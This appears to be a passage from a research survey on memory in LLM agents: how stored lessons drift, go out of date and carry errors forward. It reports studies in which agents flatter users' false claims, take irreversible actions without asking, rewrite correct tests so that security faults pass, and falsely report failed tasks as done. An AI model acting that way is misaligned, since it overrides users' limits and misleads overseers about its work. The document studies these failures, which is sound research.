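An agent can also store a false statement because a user made it. This error favours the user's opinion rather than the agent's record, so it isn't self-flattery. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls it persistent sycophancy. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and promotes a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. When the user asks in a new session for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under that method.

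The benchmark has 1,600 such tasks, which 16 models attempted in two agent programs. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% of runs in which it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so part of this gap may come from claims they would have relied on anyway. But editing the saved note did lower MiniMax-M3's failure rate, from 36.3% to 30.3% in one program and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. Newer models also relied on users' claims less often. GPT-5.5 did so in 71% and 53% of runs in the two programs, and GPT-6 Sol in 15% and 13%.

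In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a fixed preference. An agent can also drop the source of a claim before it saves anything. *XYEval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to bad advice, found that they often presented a user's misleading suggestion as their own hypothesis, in phrases such as "I think" or "My proposed fix". If the agent then fails and writes a lesson, the record of its reasoning will make the user's mistake look like the agent's own.

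## Lessons that claim too much, and the effect of repeated rewriting

A lesson can be true when an agent first writes it and become false as later rewrites remove its conditions. In an invented example, an agent handles refunds for a kitchen shop. A manufacturer recalls the March batch of its kettles, and the shop refunds customers without asking for the kettles back. The agent stores this as a lesson and then rewrites it three times, to save space or merge it with other notes.

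- Original lesson: "Refund kettles from the March batch without asking for them back, because the maker has recalled that batch."
- First rewrite: "Refund recalled products without asking for them back."
- Second rewrite, after a toaster arrived in pieces and the shop told the customer to throw it away: "Refund faulty products without asking for them back."
- Third rewrite: "Refund customers without asking for the product back."

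The first rewrite is a reasonable guess, although one recall isn't enough to establish that the shop handles every recall this way. The second is riskier, because the shop may want to repair a faulty mixer. An agent following the third would give away the stock. Every observation behind these notes was accurate, and each rewrite dropped only one condition: first the batch, then the recall, then the fault.

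Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, describe such errors with sets. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the experience H justifies the lesson, and sc(m) the situations that the written note m covers. The note is too broad if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

which means that it covers at least one situation the experience doesn't justify. An agent can also misapply a note that is narrow enough. If the refund agent reads the original lesson about kettles and then lets a customer keep an unwanted toaster, the wording of the note isn't to blame.

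### One pass and a stream of updates

Several designs, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet, rewrite their memory after every task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what this does to lessons drawn from correct solutions. Their main test uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They generated the puzzles from six families, which differ in the objects the puzzle's rule selects, such as the largest object or everything inside a frame, so they could check whether the model had grouped its experiences correctly.

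In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory. In one version, it read all the solutions in a single pass. In the other, it received them one at a time, updated its memory after each puzzle, and went through the set ten times. It then tried the same puzzles with its lessons in the input. It solved 18 of the 19 with the memory from the single pass, but only 10 with the memory from the stream.

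The paper reports the second result inconsistently. According to the abstract, GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but the main text gives 54% as its accuracy and 46% as its failure rate, and a figure shows an accuracy of 52.6%. The appendix gives a count of 10 out of 19, which matches the accuracy in the figure. The abstract has therefore swapped success and failure, and GPT-5.4 failed on nine puzzles, or 47%.

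When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, the gap was smaller. GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% with the memory from a single pass and 55.8% with the memory from the stream. They also enlarged the set to 33 puzzles and ran the stream on those:

| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of the stream | 55.1% | 22 |
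| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

These figures cast doubt on the starting point of 100%. The researchers say they chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. If it had solved the original 19 every time and the other 14 half the time, its average would have been 79%, well above 58.5%. It probably solved some of the 19 by luck and would have failed some of them on a second try even without memory. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first and tenth rounds is better evidence, because luck in choosing the puzzles affects both figures equally. The model saw no new puzzles in those nine rounds, and every solution it read was correct.

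The lessons show how this can happen. After one run of ten rounds over 19 puzzles, the memory held a single entry, an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. GPT-5.4 was then given a puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. It wrote a short program that solved all ten test grids when it had no memory, but with the entry in its input it wrote a program based on frames and failed on all ten.

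Input length doesn't explain the losses, since accuracy fell by less than four points when the researchers padded the input with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens. Better instructions for the solver recovered part of the loss, raising its accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3% in one test. The instructions, generated by GEPA, the automatic method for improving prompts, were to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint.

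### Rise and decline over many updates

In several other tests, memory helped at first and then became less useful. In one, GPT-5.4 condensed 768 successful household trajectories from ALFWorld into ten lessons. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the memory 200 times, each time with six more examples. The largest of three Qwen models solved 19 of 48 tasks without memory, 41 with the original lessons, and 22 after the rewrites. The two smaller models each solved 15 without memory. Both improved to 35 after 20 rewrites, then fell to 15 and 16.

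By then, 21 of the 38 entries included an instruction to light objects with the desk lamp, which only 8 of the 48 tasks required. Two entries were identical. The rewrites had also removed the useful advice that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

A small model may simply be bad at this work, so Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own memory. Each ran in OpenCode, a program for coding agents, with its maximum reasoning budget, and could inspect, revise and delete entries. The table shows how many of 50 puzzles each model solved.

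| Model | No memory | Best score | Updates before best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 32 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 64 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 64 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 128 | 9 |

The best score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so a later score will usually be lower even if the memory hasn't deteriorated. This could account for much of the decline in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but probably not for the loss of 11 puzzles in each of the other two models. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its final memory than without any. The same caution applies to the paper's test of seven published memory systems, which all fell from their best score in at least one setting. The largest fall was 50 points, for ACE with GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld. With Claude Sonnet 5, ACE fell 10 points on the same benchmark.

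More recent evidence shows that a model can rewrite its memory repeatedly and keep most of what matters. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night the model read the day's transcript and added, updated or merged entries in its memory, which was limited to 117,000 tokens. After ten nights it answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14% when a memory of the same size held only the latest messages. With the rewritten memory, it remembered old facts about as well as new ones.

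Claude Opus 5.5 could also apply what it had learned. In one conversation, a user ran out of time and abandoned a half-repotted plant. The transcripts showed that this user only ever had about 15 minutes, so a good answer to a later request would split the work into short parts. The model acted on such facts in 64% of cases when the new task resembled the old one and in 53% when it didn't, compared with 8% when the memory held only recent messages. But these were facts about users, and the model rewrote its memory ten times, not hundreds. Zou's results therefore don't show that Claude Opus 5.5 would avoid the decline in the puzzle experiments.

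### Wrong grouping, lost conditions and narrow input

Zhang and colleagues trace the faulty lessons to three causes. One is that the model groups experiences that don't belong together. When it could choose what to keep, it had to see 568 examples before it had stored some from all six puzzle families. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged different families. One entry correctly described puzzles about objects inside a frame, but then added instructions to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and mark the centre of the inner one. The model had taken these steps from two other families, and no puzzle combined them.

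Another cause is the loss of conditions, as in the kettle example. In a science simulation, one stored entry recommended a lighter, fire or oven for changing a substance's state, which is useful for boiling water but not for freezing it. The researchers compared a memory that covered all the tasks so far with one written only for the current task. Over 15 tasks, the shared memory accumulated about five times as many overgeneral entries, as counted by a language model.

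ExpeL's vote counts can hide such a loss. In one run, the top rule began with 28 votes as specific advice for tasks such as examining an object with a lamp. After 200 updates it had 99 votes, but it had become advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which is too general to help with any task. ExpeL counts each edit as a vote and doesn't reset the count when an edit changes the meaning, so about 80 of those votes had gone to earlier versions of the rule.

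The third cause is narrow input. GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times while seeing only one puzzle, in which the solver had to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size" as an example of what to measure. The fiftieth referred to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute" and no longer specified size. The model may have dropped this detail because it had no other puzzles to distinguish this one from. In a related test, lessons from a single family kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

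Zhang suggests a common explanation in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web article about the study. In each update, the model generates new text from its previous text. Specific details are the hardest to predict, so they are the most likely to disappear, and the entry drifts towards the text the model predicts for a good lesson. This fits the vague late entries well, but the experiments didn't test it against other explanations.

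They tested which part of an update causes the damage. The table gives GPT-5.4's success rate on new puzzles after 400 updates, one per puzzle. The scores for lessons the model couldn't edit appear to come from single runs, and the others are averages of ten runs.

| What the solver could read | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could edit | 43.2% |
| Lessons that the model could only add to | 50.0% |
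| Lessons that the model could add or delete but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons that the model added without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Raw episodes in words | 70.4% |
| Raw episodes as program code | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call editing old entries the most damaging step. Forbidding edits while still allowing deletion raised success by 20.8 points. But hiding the old lessons from the model as it wrote new ones raised success by 20.0 points, so showing it the old lessons seems about equally harmful. When the model processed eight puzzles at a time, hiding the old lessons no longer helped. It also led to nearly five times as many entries, because the model wrote new ones without access to those already in memory, and the memory eventually outgrew the context window.

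The researchers also conclude that a model loses some information when it first turns an episode into a lesson, since even the best lessons scored below the program code. But those lessons did as well as raw episodes described in words, and code may have scored higher because the solver could copy parts of it directly. On these puzzles, writing a lesson once seems to do little harm compared with rewriting it hundreds of times.

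### Raw episodes and the case for abstraction

Zhang and colleagues also compared written lessons with the episodes they came from. On household tasks, they placed up to several hundred earlier episodes in the agent's input. The table gives average success rates over four repeats.

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| All episodes | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| ACE | 75.3% | 60.4% |
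| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% | 48.2% |

The episodes did much better than the lessons here, but the results on AppWorld were mixed, and lessons from ACE gave the best score with two of the four models. The paper's tables also label the episodes as summarised, and for AppWorld a language model had condensed each trajectory into prose. The paper therefore compares separate accounts of single episodes with lessons merged from many.

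Stored episodes are most useful when the new task resembles the old ones, and all the household tasks came from the same six types. Kim and colleagues gave coding agents memories from other benchmarks, whose tasks were much less similar. On a set of command-line tasks, stored trajectories lowered GPT-5-mini's success rate from 31.5% to 27.0%, while general insights raised it to 36.0%. Much of what carried over was working practice, such as inspecting a program's structure first and checking the result afterwards. *MemTransfer* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a warehouse task, where agents did better with more demonstrations of the same task but worse when histories from other tasks replaced them. A raw episode records the conditions it came from, but an agent can still apply it to the wrong case.

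Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that agents can't rely on raw episodes forever, because an agent's history keeps growing and it is hard to combine parts of many separate episodes to solve a new problem. They think saving space and carrying knowledge to new tasks will ultimately require abstraction. They advise writing general lessons selectively, after seeing more evidence, and keeping the episodes behind them. Waiting seems to help. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on new puzzles when it had to update its lessons after every puzzle, and 59.0% when it updated them after every 32.

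Repeated updates can also improve a lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld that ran out of actions before it could find an apple and a potato. After it found such objects in later tasks, it updated its memory to attribute the early failures to the number of actions that searching takes. A lesson about the desk lamp also became more general and lost details of individual episodes as the agent used the lamp with different kinds of object. These are selected cases from one run, but they show the agent dropping details that proved irrelevant in later tasks, which is the kind of generalisation developers want.

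### Notes about rigour and empathy

In the puzzle experiments, lessons lost their conditions over many rewrites. Liang and colleagues found that this can happen after one harmless conversation. They wrote ten messages in which a user describes a painful event, asks for kindness instead of advice, and mentions a hobby in which criticism hurts. In ten others, a user has suffered because feedback failed to point out errors, and is tired of reassurance. Five Claude models responded to these messages and saved notes about the user for future sessions.

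In a new session, with the note in its input, each model judged work that the user claimed to have written. To test whether empathy notes made the models too lenient, the researchers used 992 incorrect maths solutions, 296 arguments with known fallacies, and 200 pairs of poems in which the user claimed to have written the weaker one. To test whether rigour notes made them too harsh, they used 40 sound arguments and 200 pairs in which the user claimed to have written the stronger poem. They compared each model's judgements with those it made without memory.

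| Note and error | Model | No memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour: finds a flaw in a sound argument | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60.5% |
| Rigour: finds a flaw in a sound argument | Claude Sonnet 5 | at most 4% | 64.5% |
| Empathy: accepts an incorrect maths solution | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| Empathy: accepts an incorrect maths solution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.6% | 21.8% |
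| Empathy: misses a fallacy | Claude Fable 5 | 18.7% | 24.2% |
| Empathy: prefers the user's weaker poem | Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 84.0% |

Rigour notes made all five models criticise sound arguments far more often. Empathy notes had a smaller and less consistent effect on factual errors. With them, four of the five models accepted significantly more incorrect maths solutions, and three missed significantly more fallacies. The wording of the notes may explain part of this difference, since about 92% of the rigour notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with 48% of the empathy notes.

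In one example, a user who had failed an exam asked for kindness, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a note to lead with warmth and not jump to fixes when the user was hurting. The user later asked for comments on a probability problem, giving the answer as 12/221 instead of 11/221. The model missed the mistake in 2 of 10 tries without memory and in 9 of 10 with notes from the ten empathy messages. The note limited its advice to times when the user was venting or hurting, so the model applied it more broadly than it was written.

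The figure for sound arguments may overstate the harm. There were only 40 arguments, all short, and a strict reader can find something vague in almost any short argument. A user who asks for severe criticism may also want to hear about minor weaknesses. Grades for olympiad proofs are better evidence, because the researchers could compare them with reference grades. Rigour notes led all five models to mark down strong proofs, but by at most about a fifth of a grade on a four-grade scale. Empathy notes raised the grades of flawed proofs for only two of the models. So the bias is real, but it was much smaller when the task had a clear standard of correctness.

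Liang and colleagues found larger effects when the notes contained permissions or procedures. In one test, a user told the agent not to ask for confirmation during a minor clean-up, such as deleting old benchmark results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote in its notes that the user didn't want to be asked before actions in general. In simulated high-stakes tasks, it took irreversible actions without asking in about 80% of runs with such notes, about 33% with transcripts of the clean-ups instead, and less than 1% without memory. Claude Fable 5 did so in about 5% of runs with its own notes.

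The other experiment used a sound lesson about repairing software. The agent first updated ten outdated tests to match correct code. It was then given cases in which the test was correct but a security or safety check in the code was broken. In 82.3% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. The rate was 0.8% with transcripts and 3.2% without memory. The researchers designed these cases to fall outside the lesson's scope, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

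More careful wording alone may not prevent such errors. A language model judged 93% of 599 permission notes to be broader than the user's instruction, but these ratings only weakly predicted what an agent would do. Agents with notes rated as fairly narrow took unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for agents with the broadest notes.

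## How a stored lesson steers later behaviour and resists correction

An agent can follow a stored lesson even after noticing a reason not to. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, notes led agents to rewrite correct tests. One agent mentioned the bug in a permission check but still changed the test to expect that an unknown role could delete records.

Lessons affect later work in three ways. An agent may imitate a stored case that resembles the new task, avoid something a lesson warns against, or use a lesson as a premise when it writes new ones. The office agent's mistaken lesson about brackets could affect it in all three ways. The agent might compress a small file because it compressed the last one. It might stop uploading files whose names it can't change. And if an upload later fails on a second site for some other reason, it might conclude that document sites in general reject brackets.

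### Imitation of similar cases

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store past tasks with their answers. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a path for a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. For each new task, a program retrieves one to four similar past tasks and shows them to the model, which was GPT-4o-mini in most experiments.

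Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and worked through at least 1,200 tasks. The researchers compared four rules for what to add to the memory. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Device attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
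| Attempts that agreed with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On two of the three jobs, an agent that stored everything did worse than one that stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following". The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. This correlation doesn't prove that the agent copied, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

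A further test with the driving agent is more convincing. The researchers retrieved the same examples but replaced the agent's stored answers with the correct paths. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the examples had been lowering its success. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between its results with and without the corrections kept growing, as one would expect if it copied an error, stored the result and later copied that too. When it stored only good attempts, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

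These memories were past answers rather than written lessons, and the best rule needed an answer key. Storing only successes may not be enough, because some runs that look correct are misleading examples for later tasks, according to the 2026 version of the paper.

Models can imitate a failed action even when the input warns them that it failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on tool calls. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the input, every model became more likely to write the same call again. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came simply from having the call's text in the input. The experiment didn't use stored lessons, but it suggests that a lesson for a small model should describe the right command without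 quoting the wrong one.

### Deleting knowledge from an agent's files

*Is this machine playing?* tested which parts of an agent's memory mattered by deleting specific knowledge from agents' files, since comparing agents with and without memory can't show this. Before the deletions, 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. They had no assigned task. Every hour, the program ended the session and put the objects back but kept the agent's files, which included one for general knowledge and another for a log of events.

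The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour goals and compared them with 13 new agents, whose memory files were blank. Experience usually helped. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, as did two of the new ones. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. But when the goal was a single tall tower, the two groups did about equally well, and two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any new agent's.

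To find out why, the researchers chose three agents and erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from both files. They ran the original and edited versions five times on each goal.

| Deleted knowledge | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Agent 2: throwing the rock hard creates new blocks | Five-block towers fell from 6 to 2 on average, and the other three goals were unaffected |
| Agent 7: placing blocks doesn't stack them reliably, so throw them (false) | The agent built taller towers |
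| Agent 1: throwing a block during a jump sends it higher | The first successful throw onto the Spire took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds, but the agent put more objects there |

The result for Agent 2 makes sense, since twelve blocks are enough for only two towers of five. It is also good evidence that the text caused the behaviour, because the deletion affected only the goal that required the technique. Agent 7 improved after losing a false belief, with no new information about how to build. Agent 1's technique was real, but knowing it seems to have made the agent less likely to carry objects up and place them, a slower but more reliable method.

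The researchers selected these three agents, and the five runs repeat a test of the same memory, so the experiment can't show how common such beliefs are. They also removed every mention of the claim at once. Deleting a single entry might have had less effect if the claim also appeared elsewhere in the files.

### The avoidance trap

Agent 7 had a note in memory to throw blocks instead of placing them, so it had little chance to find out that placing them works. Du calls this self-reinforcing error and warns that the harm grows the longer the agent runs, since one wrong reflection may influence thousands of decisions.

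Suppose an agent believes that a sound tool is broken and tries it in only 2% of tasks, perhaps when nothing else is available. If each task has the same chance of being one of these, the average wait for contrary evidence is

1 / 0.02 = 50 tasks

If agents have a 2% chance of trying the tool on each task, about half will try it within 35 tasks, but 13% still won't have tried it after 100 (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13). If the tool works nine times in ten, the average wait for a success rises from 50 tasks to about 56 (1 / (0.02 × 0.9)), and one agent in ten sees its first try fail, which seems to confirm the lesson. An agent that needs three successes before it drops the lesson will take about 167 tasks on average.

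The wait causes more failures if the alternative is worse. In the earlier example, one tool succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%, so avoiding the better one for 49 tasks causes about 15 extra failures. The opposite mistake is much easier to correct, because an agent that believes a broken tool works will use it on the next task and see it fail.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Learners repeat what has worked, so they become biased against options that at first looked worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. Denrell and March use this bias to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk when they are not.

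*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that a bias remains even when a poor first impression makes the learner try an option less often rather than avoid it completely. In one example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner sees two payoffs, then samples ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative.

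- After a first average of +1, the expected final average is (2 + 0) / 12, or about 0.17.
- After a first average of −1, it is (−2 + 0) / 3, or about −0.67.

Bad first impressions therefore last longer than good ones. The final average across all learners is −0.141, and 58.7% of them end with a negative average. This bias arises even though every learner averages its payoffs correctly. It disappears with enough evidence, but an agent that tries a tool in 2% of tasks collects evidence slowly.

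An agent can correct a false lesson by occasionally retrying what failed, as one island agent did. It had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. When it later tried again at a greater height, the rock stayed in place, and the agent could stand on it to climb. But this agent had no work to finish and was free to experiment. An agent with a deadline has a reason to avoid a tool it has recorded as broken, and such records are sometimes right. Denrell and March point out that slower or less reliable learning protects good options from early rejection but also makes a learner more likely to persist with bad ones.

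### Experience that has gone out of date

An agent that overrates a tool should discover this by using it, but only if it can see the tool's failures. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, services changed without notice and accepted outdated requests without returning an error. For example, a calendar renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". An agent that had used the calendar before still wrote "attendees", although the current tool definition in its input listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request but stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting.

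Missing documentation partly explains the results described earlier, but Xu and colleagues found that outdated experience also greatly lowered success rates when the documentation was complete and could be found with one search. Agents without experience then succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. In 347 of the 348 failures in these tests, the agent reported the task as done.

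Experienced agents largely stopped checking the documentation, whether their experience was current or outdated. When only the documentation listed the correct fields, they searched it in at most 6% of runs, while agents without experience searched it in every run. One model noticed that the definition no longer included a field but used the field anyway, explaining, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

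More experience made this worse. Agents succeeded in 46% of tasks on the changed service after one earlier task of the same kind, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. On an unchanged service, they succeeded at least 97% of the time, so their record gave them no reason to check again.

Outdated experience lowered performance by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, but by 20 to 30 points when the agent had only files, retrieved notes or saved scripts. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often. Xu and colleagues didn't test why, but one possible reason is that a note leaves out much of the earlier request, so the agent has less to copy.

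Telling the agents about the change with an update notice and a version number raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Seeing the result helped far more. When agents made an outdated request and then looked at what the service had stored, they corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 runs. The services were small and each changed in one detail, so the rates may differ in real use, but some commercial services also silently accept outdated requests.

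### Lessons as premises for new lessons

An agent that follows a faulty rule leaves a record of doing so. If it later uses that record to write new rules, it may repeat the fault in them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. It makes correction harder, because deleting the original rule leaves in place the trajectories it influenced and any later rules based on them.

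The table compares several kinds of memory on household, shopping and science tasks. Each figure is the success rate on new tasks, averaged over all nine combinations of three open models and three benchmarks.

| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Past trajectories | 53.5% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Past trajectories and stored lessons | 49.3% |
| Past trajectories, with any lessons discarded after one task | 59.9% |

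Adding stored lessons to the trajectories lowered success in seven of the nine combinations, as we would expect if faulty lessons persist. But lessons can also do harm by being vague or taking up space, and the best design also had the advantage of learning from past results which kind of guidance to write for each task. The evidence for the loop is a statistical association between earlier and later lessons, which is consistent with lessons reproducing errors but doesn't prove that they do.

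*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the loop in a much simpler setting. A memory store starts with ten records about one number, such as a figure for an invented company. Nine of them contain the same false value, which differs from the true one by a single digit. At each step, a program picks eight records at random, the model answers a plain question about the number, and the program adds the answer to the store. This step is repeated 150 times, and no record is ever removed.

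The stores rarely ended up evenly mixed. In 220 runs with five models, 79% ended with more than half of the records false, often nearly all of them, while most of the others had largely cleared the error. Two runs of Gemma 3 27B ended very differently even though seven of the first eight records were false in both. In one run, the model answered correctly, went on to write the correct value in 148 of 150 steps, and finished with 6.9% of the records false. In the other, it gave the false value, repeated it in 146 steps, and finished with 99.4% false.

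The average change in the store follows a simple rule:

change in f ≈ (g − f) / n

The model writes its answers to the store, so the share of false records, f, tends to fall when the chance that the next answer is false, g, is smaller than f. When errors are rare, the chance that one of the eight retrieved records is false is about 8f. If the model repeats a lone false record with probability c, then g is about 8f × c, so the error spreads only if c is greater than one eighth. In a test with 36 real capital cities, this threshold predicted whether f rose or fell in 353 of 360 runs.

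The rule works less well when most records are false from the start. Four of the five models wrote false answers less often than is needed for the error to spread under the rule, yet most of their runs still ended with mostly false records. The first few answers seem to decide the outcome, and the researchers cannot explain why it settles so early.

Some conditions did make takeover less likely:

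- **Knowledge from training.** When all eight retrieved records named the wrong capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the countries they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best.
- **Early corrections.** Fifteen correct entries at the start reduced the share of runs that ended mostly false from 47% to 20%. The same fifteen entries at the end reduced it only to 40%. One correct entry lowers a false share of 90% to 82% in a store of 10 records, but only to 89.4% in a store of 159.
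- **Retrieval by similarity.** When only one of the ten starting records was false, choosing records by similarity instead of at random cut takeovers from 53% to 3%. When nine were false, every run ended mostly false.

Chen and colleagues also withdrew several of their own claims after further runs. One was that the damage grows with a model's ability to clear errors unaided, which depended on a model whose baseline score was 0.150 in three runs but 0.729 in seven others. Another was that a model's early tendency to copy predicts how often errors take over. That correlation fell from 0.98 with three runs per model to between 0.31 and 0.80 with 44. Each run used a different invented fact, and three facts were too few to represent the rest.

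The largest limitation is that the agent saw no evidence from outside its store, except when the researchers added correct entries. Most working agents receive results from tools and users, which can expose an error. An island agent corrected itself this way after wrongly recording that it had juggled two blocks. Relying on that record, it tried three blocks and built a monument to its achievement. It then ran a longer test, which recorded 50 rounds of catches in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent realised that it had been grabbing the blocks just after releasing them, added a proper wait, and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

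### A long run of Pokémon

Correction can take much longer in a long task, as Google found when Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model family, a program summarized the model's actions every 100 turns and condensed those summaries every 1,000. The model also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second instance of the model reviewed the first instance's progress and looked for hallucinations.

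A thirsty guard in the game blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini became convinced several times that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The mistake came from training data about the remakes, not from a lesson the agent had learned in play. But the report links such fixations to the stored goals and to the second instance that was supposed to catch them. In the worst cases, which Google calls "context poisoning", false information spread through the goals and summaries and took a very long time to remove. The model could then keep pursuing an impossible goal. In a later run, the developer told the model to play like a newcomer and disregard its training knowledge of the game, and it avoided several of these errors.

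Google doesn't say how many such episodes occurred and didn't test deleting the false text. The model could have produced the same idea again from its training, so it is unclear how much the stored goals prolonged the search for the tea. In Reflexion's logs, agents sometimes repeated a false reflection for many trials, which raises a similar question.

### Whether a stored lesson is a belief

Whether Agent 7 literally believed it couldn't stack blocks by placing them depends partly on what a belief is. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. They argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook, just as someone with a normal memory believes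 it before recalling it. Otto uses his notebook as other people use their memory.

"The Extended Mind" gives conditions for counting the information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs. He carries the notebook and uses it regularly, can find the information easily, and trusts it without checking. The paper tentatively adds that he must have accepted the information at some point in the past.

The island agents come close to Otto's case. Their instructions included the sentence "These files are your memory", and the program loaded the whole file of general knowledge at the start of each session. The deletion experiments show that particular statements in these files guided the agents' behaviour. Xu and colleagues' agents also treated earlier experience as settled knowledge, saying, for example, that they "already know" the format.

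Many other stored lessons don't meet the conditions. A retrieval program may never select a lesson again, and an agent may read one without accepting it. In Nakayashiki's tests, some of the lessons that three models wrote after chance failures named the worse tool, but these lessons never led the models to choose it. Liang and colleagues' notes often changed what agents did in situations the notes didn't cover. Whether a lesson works like a belief therefore depends on its text, the model and the program that loads it.

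On another view, a stored lesson is testimony. A new session doesn't remember the earlier work and reads a report about it, much as a nurse reads notes from the previous shift. The nurse may believe the notes, but can also ask who wrote them, what that person saw and whether the patient has changed since. If a lesson records only a conclusion, like the office agent's note about brackets, the new session can't answer most of the equivalent questions.

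The two views differ on what holds the belief. On the notebook view, it is the whole system of model, program and files, so Agent 7 had its false belief even between sessions. On the testimony view, the model formed the belief again in each session when it read the file. The deletion experiment can't decide between them, because on either view the agent should build differently once the text is gone. Testimony seems the better description when a developer replaces the model but keeps the files, since the new model is reading conclusions that another model reached.

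For predicting behaviour, a lesson can reasonably count as an agent's belief if the program regularly puts it in the input, the agent acts on it across different tasks, and removing it changes what the agent does. By that standard, Agent 7 had a false belief about stacking blocks. This use of "belief" implies nothing about consciousness, and it excludes notes that the agent never reads.

The testimony view is more helpful when the files conflict. The juggling agent replaced the false recipe in its general notes, but its instructions forbade it to delete old entries from the log of events, so it could only add a later entry explaining that the first success hadn't been real. The agent therefore starts every new session with summaries of both entries in its input and has to work out which to trust.

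## How a lesson can be checked before and after it is stored

Better failure signals and more neutral instructions can improve a lesson while the model is writing it. Once the text exists, someone still has to find out whether it is right. Three things help with that, and a memory system can have any one of them without the others:

- a link from the lesson to the record behind it;
- a judge whose mistakes differ from those of the model that wrote the lesson;
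- a way to revise or withdraw the lesson later.

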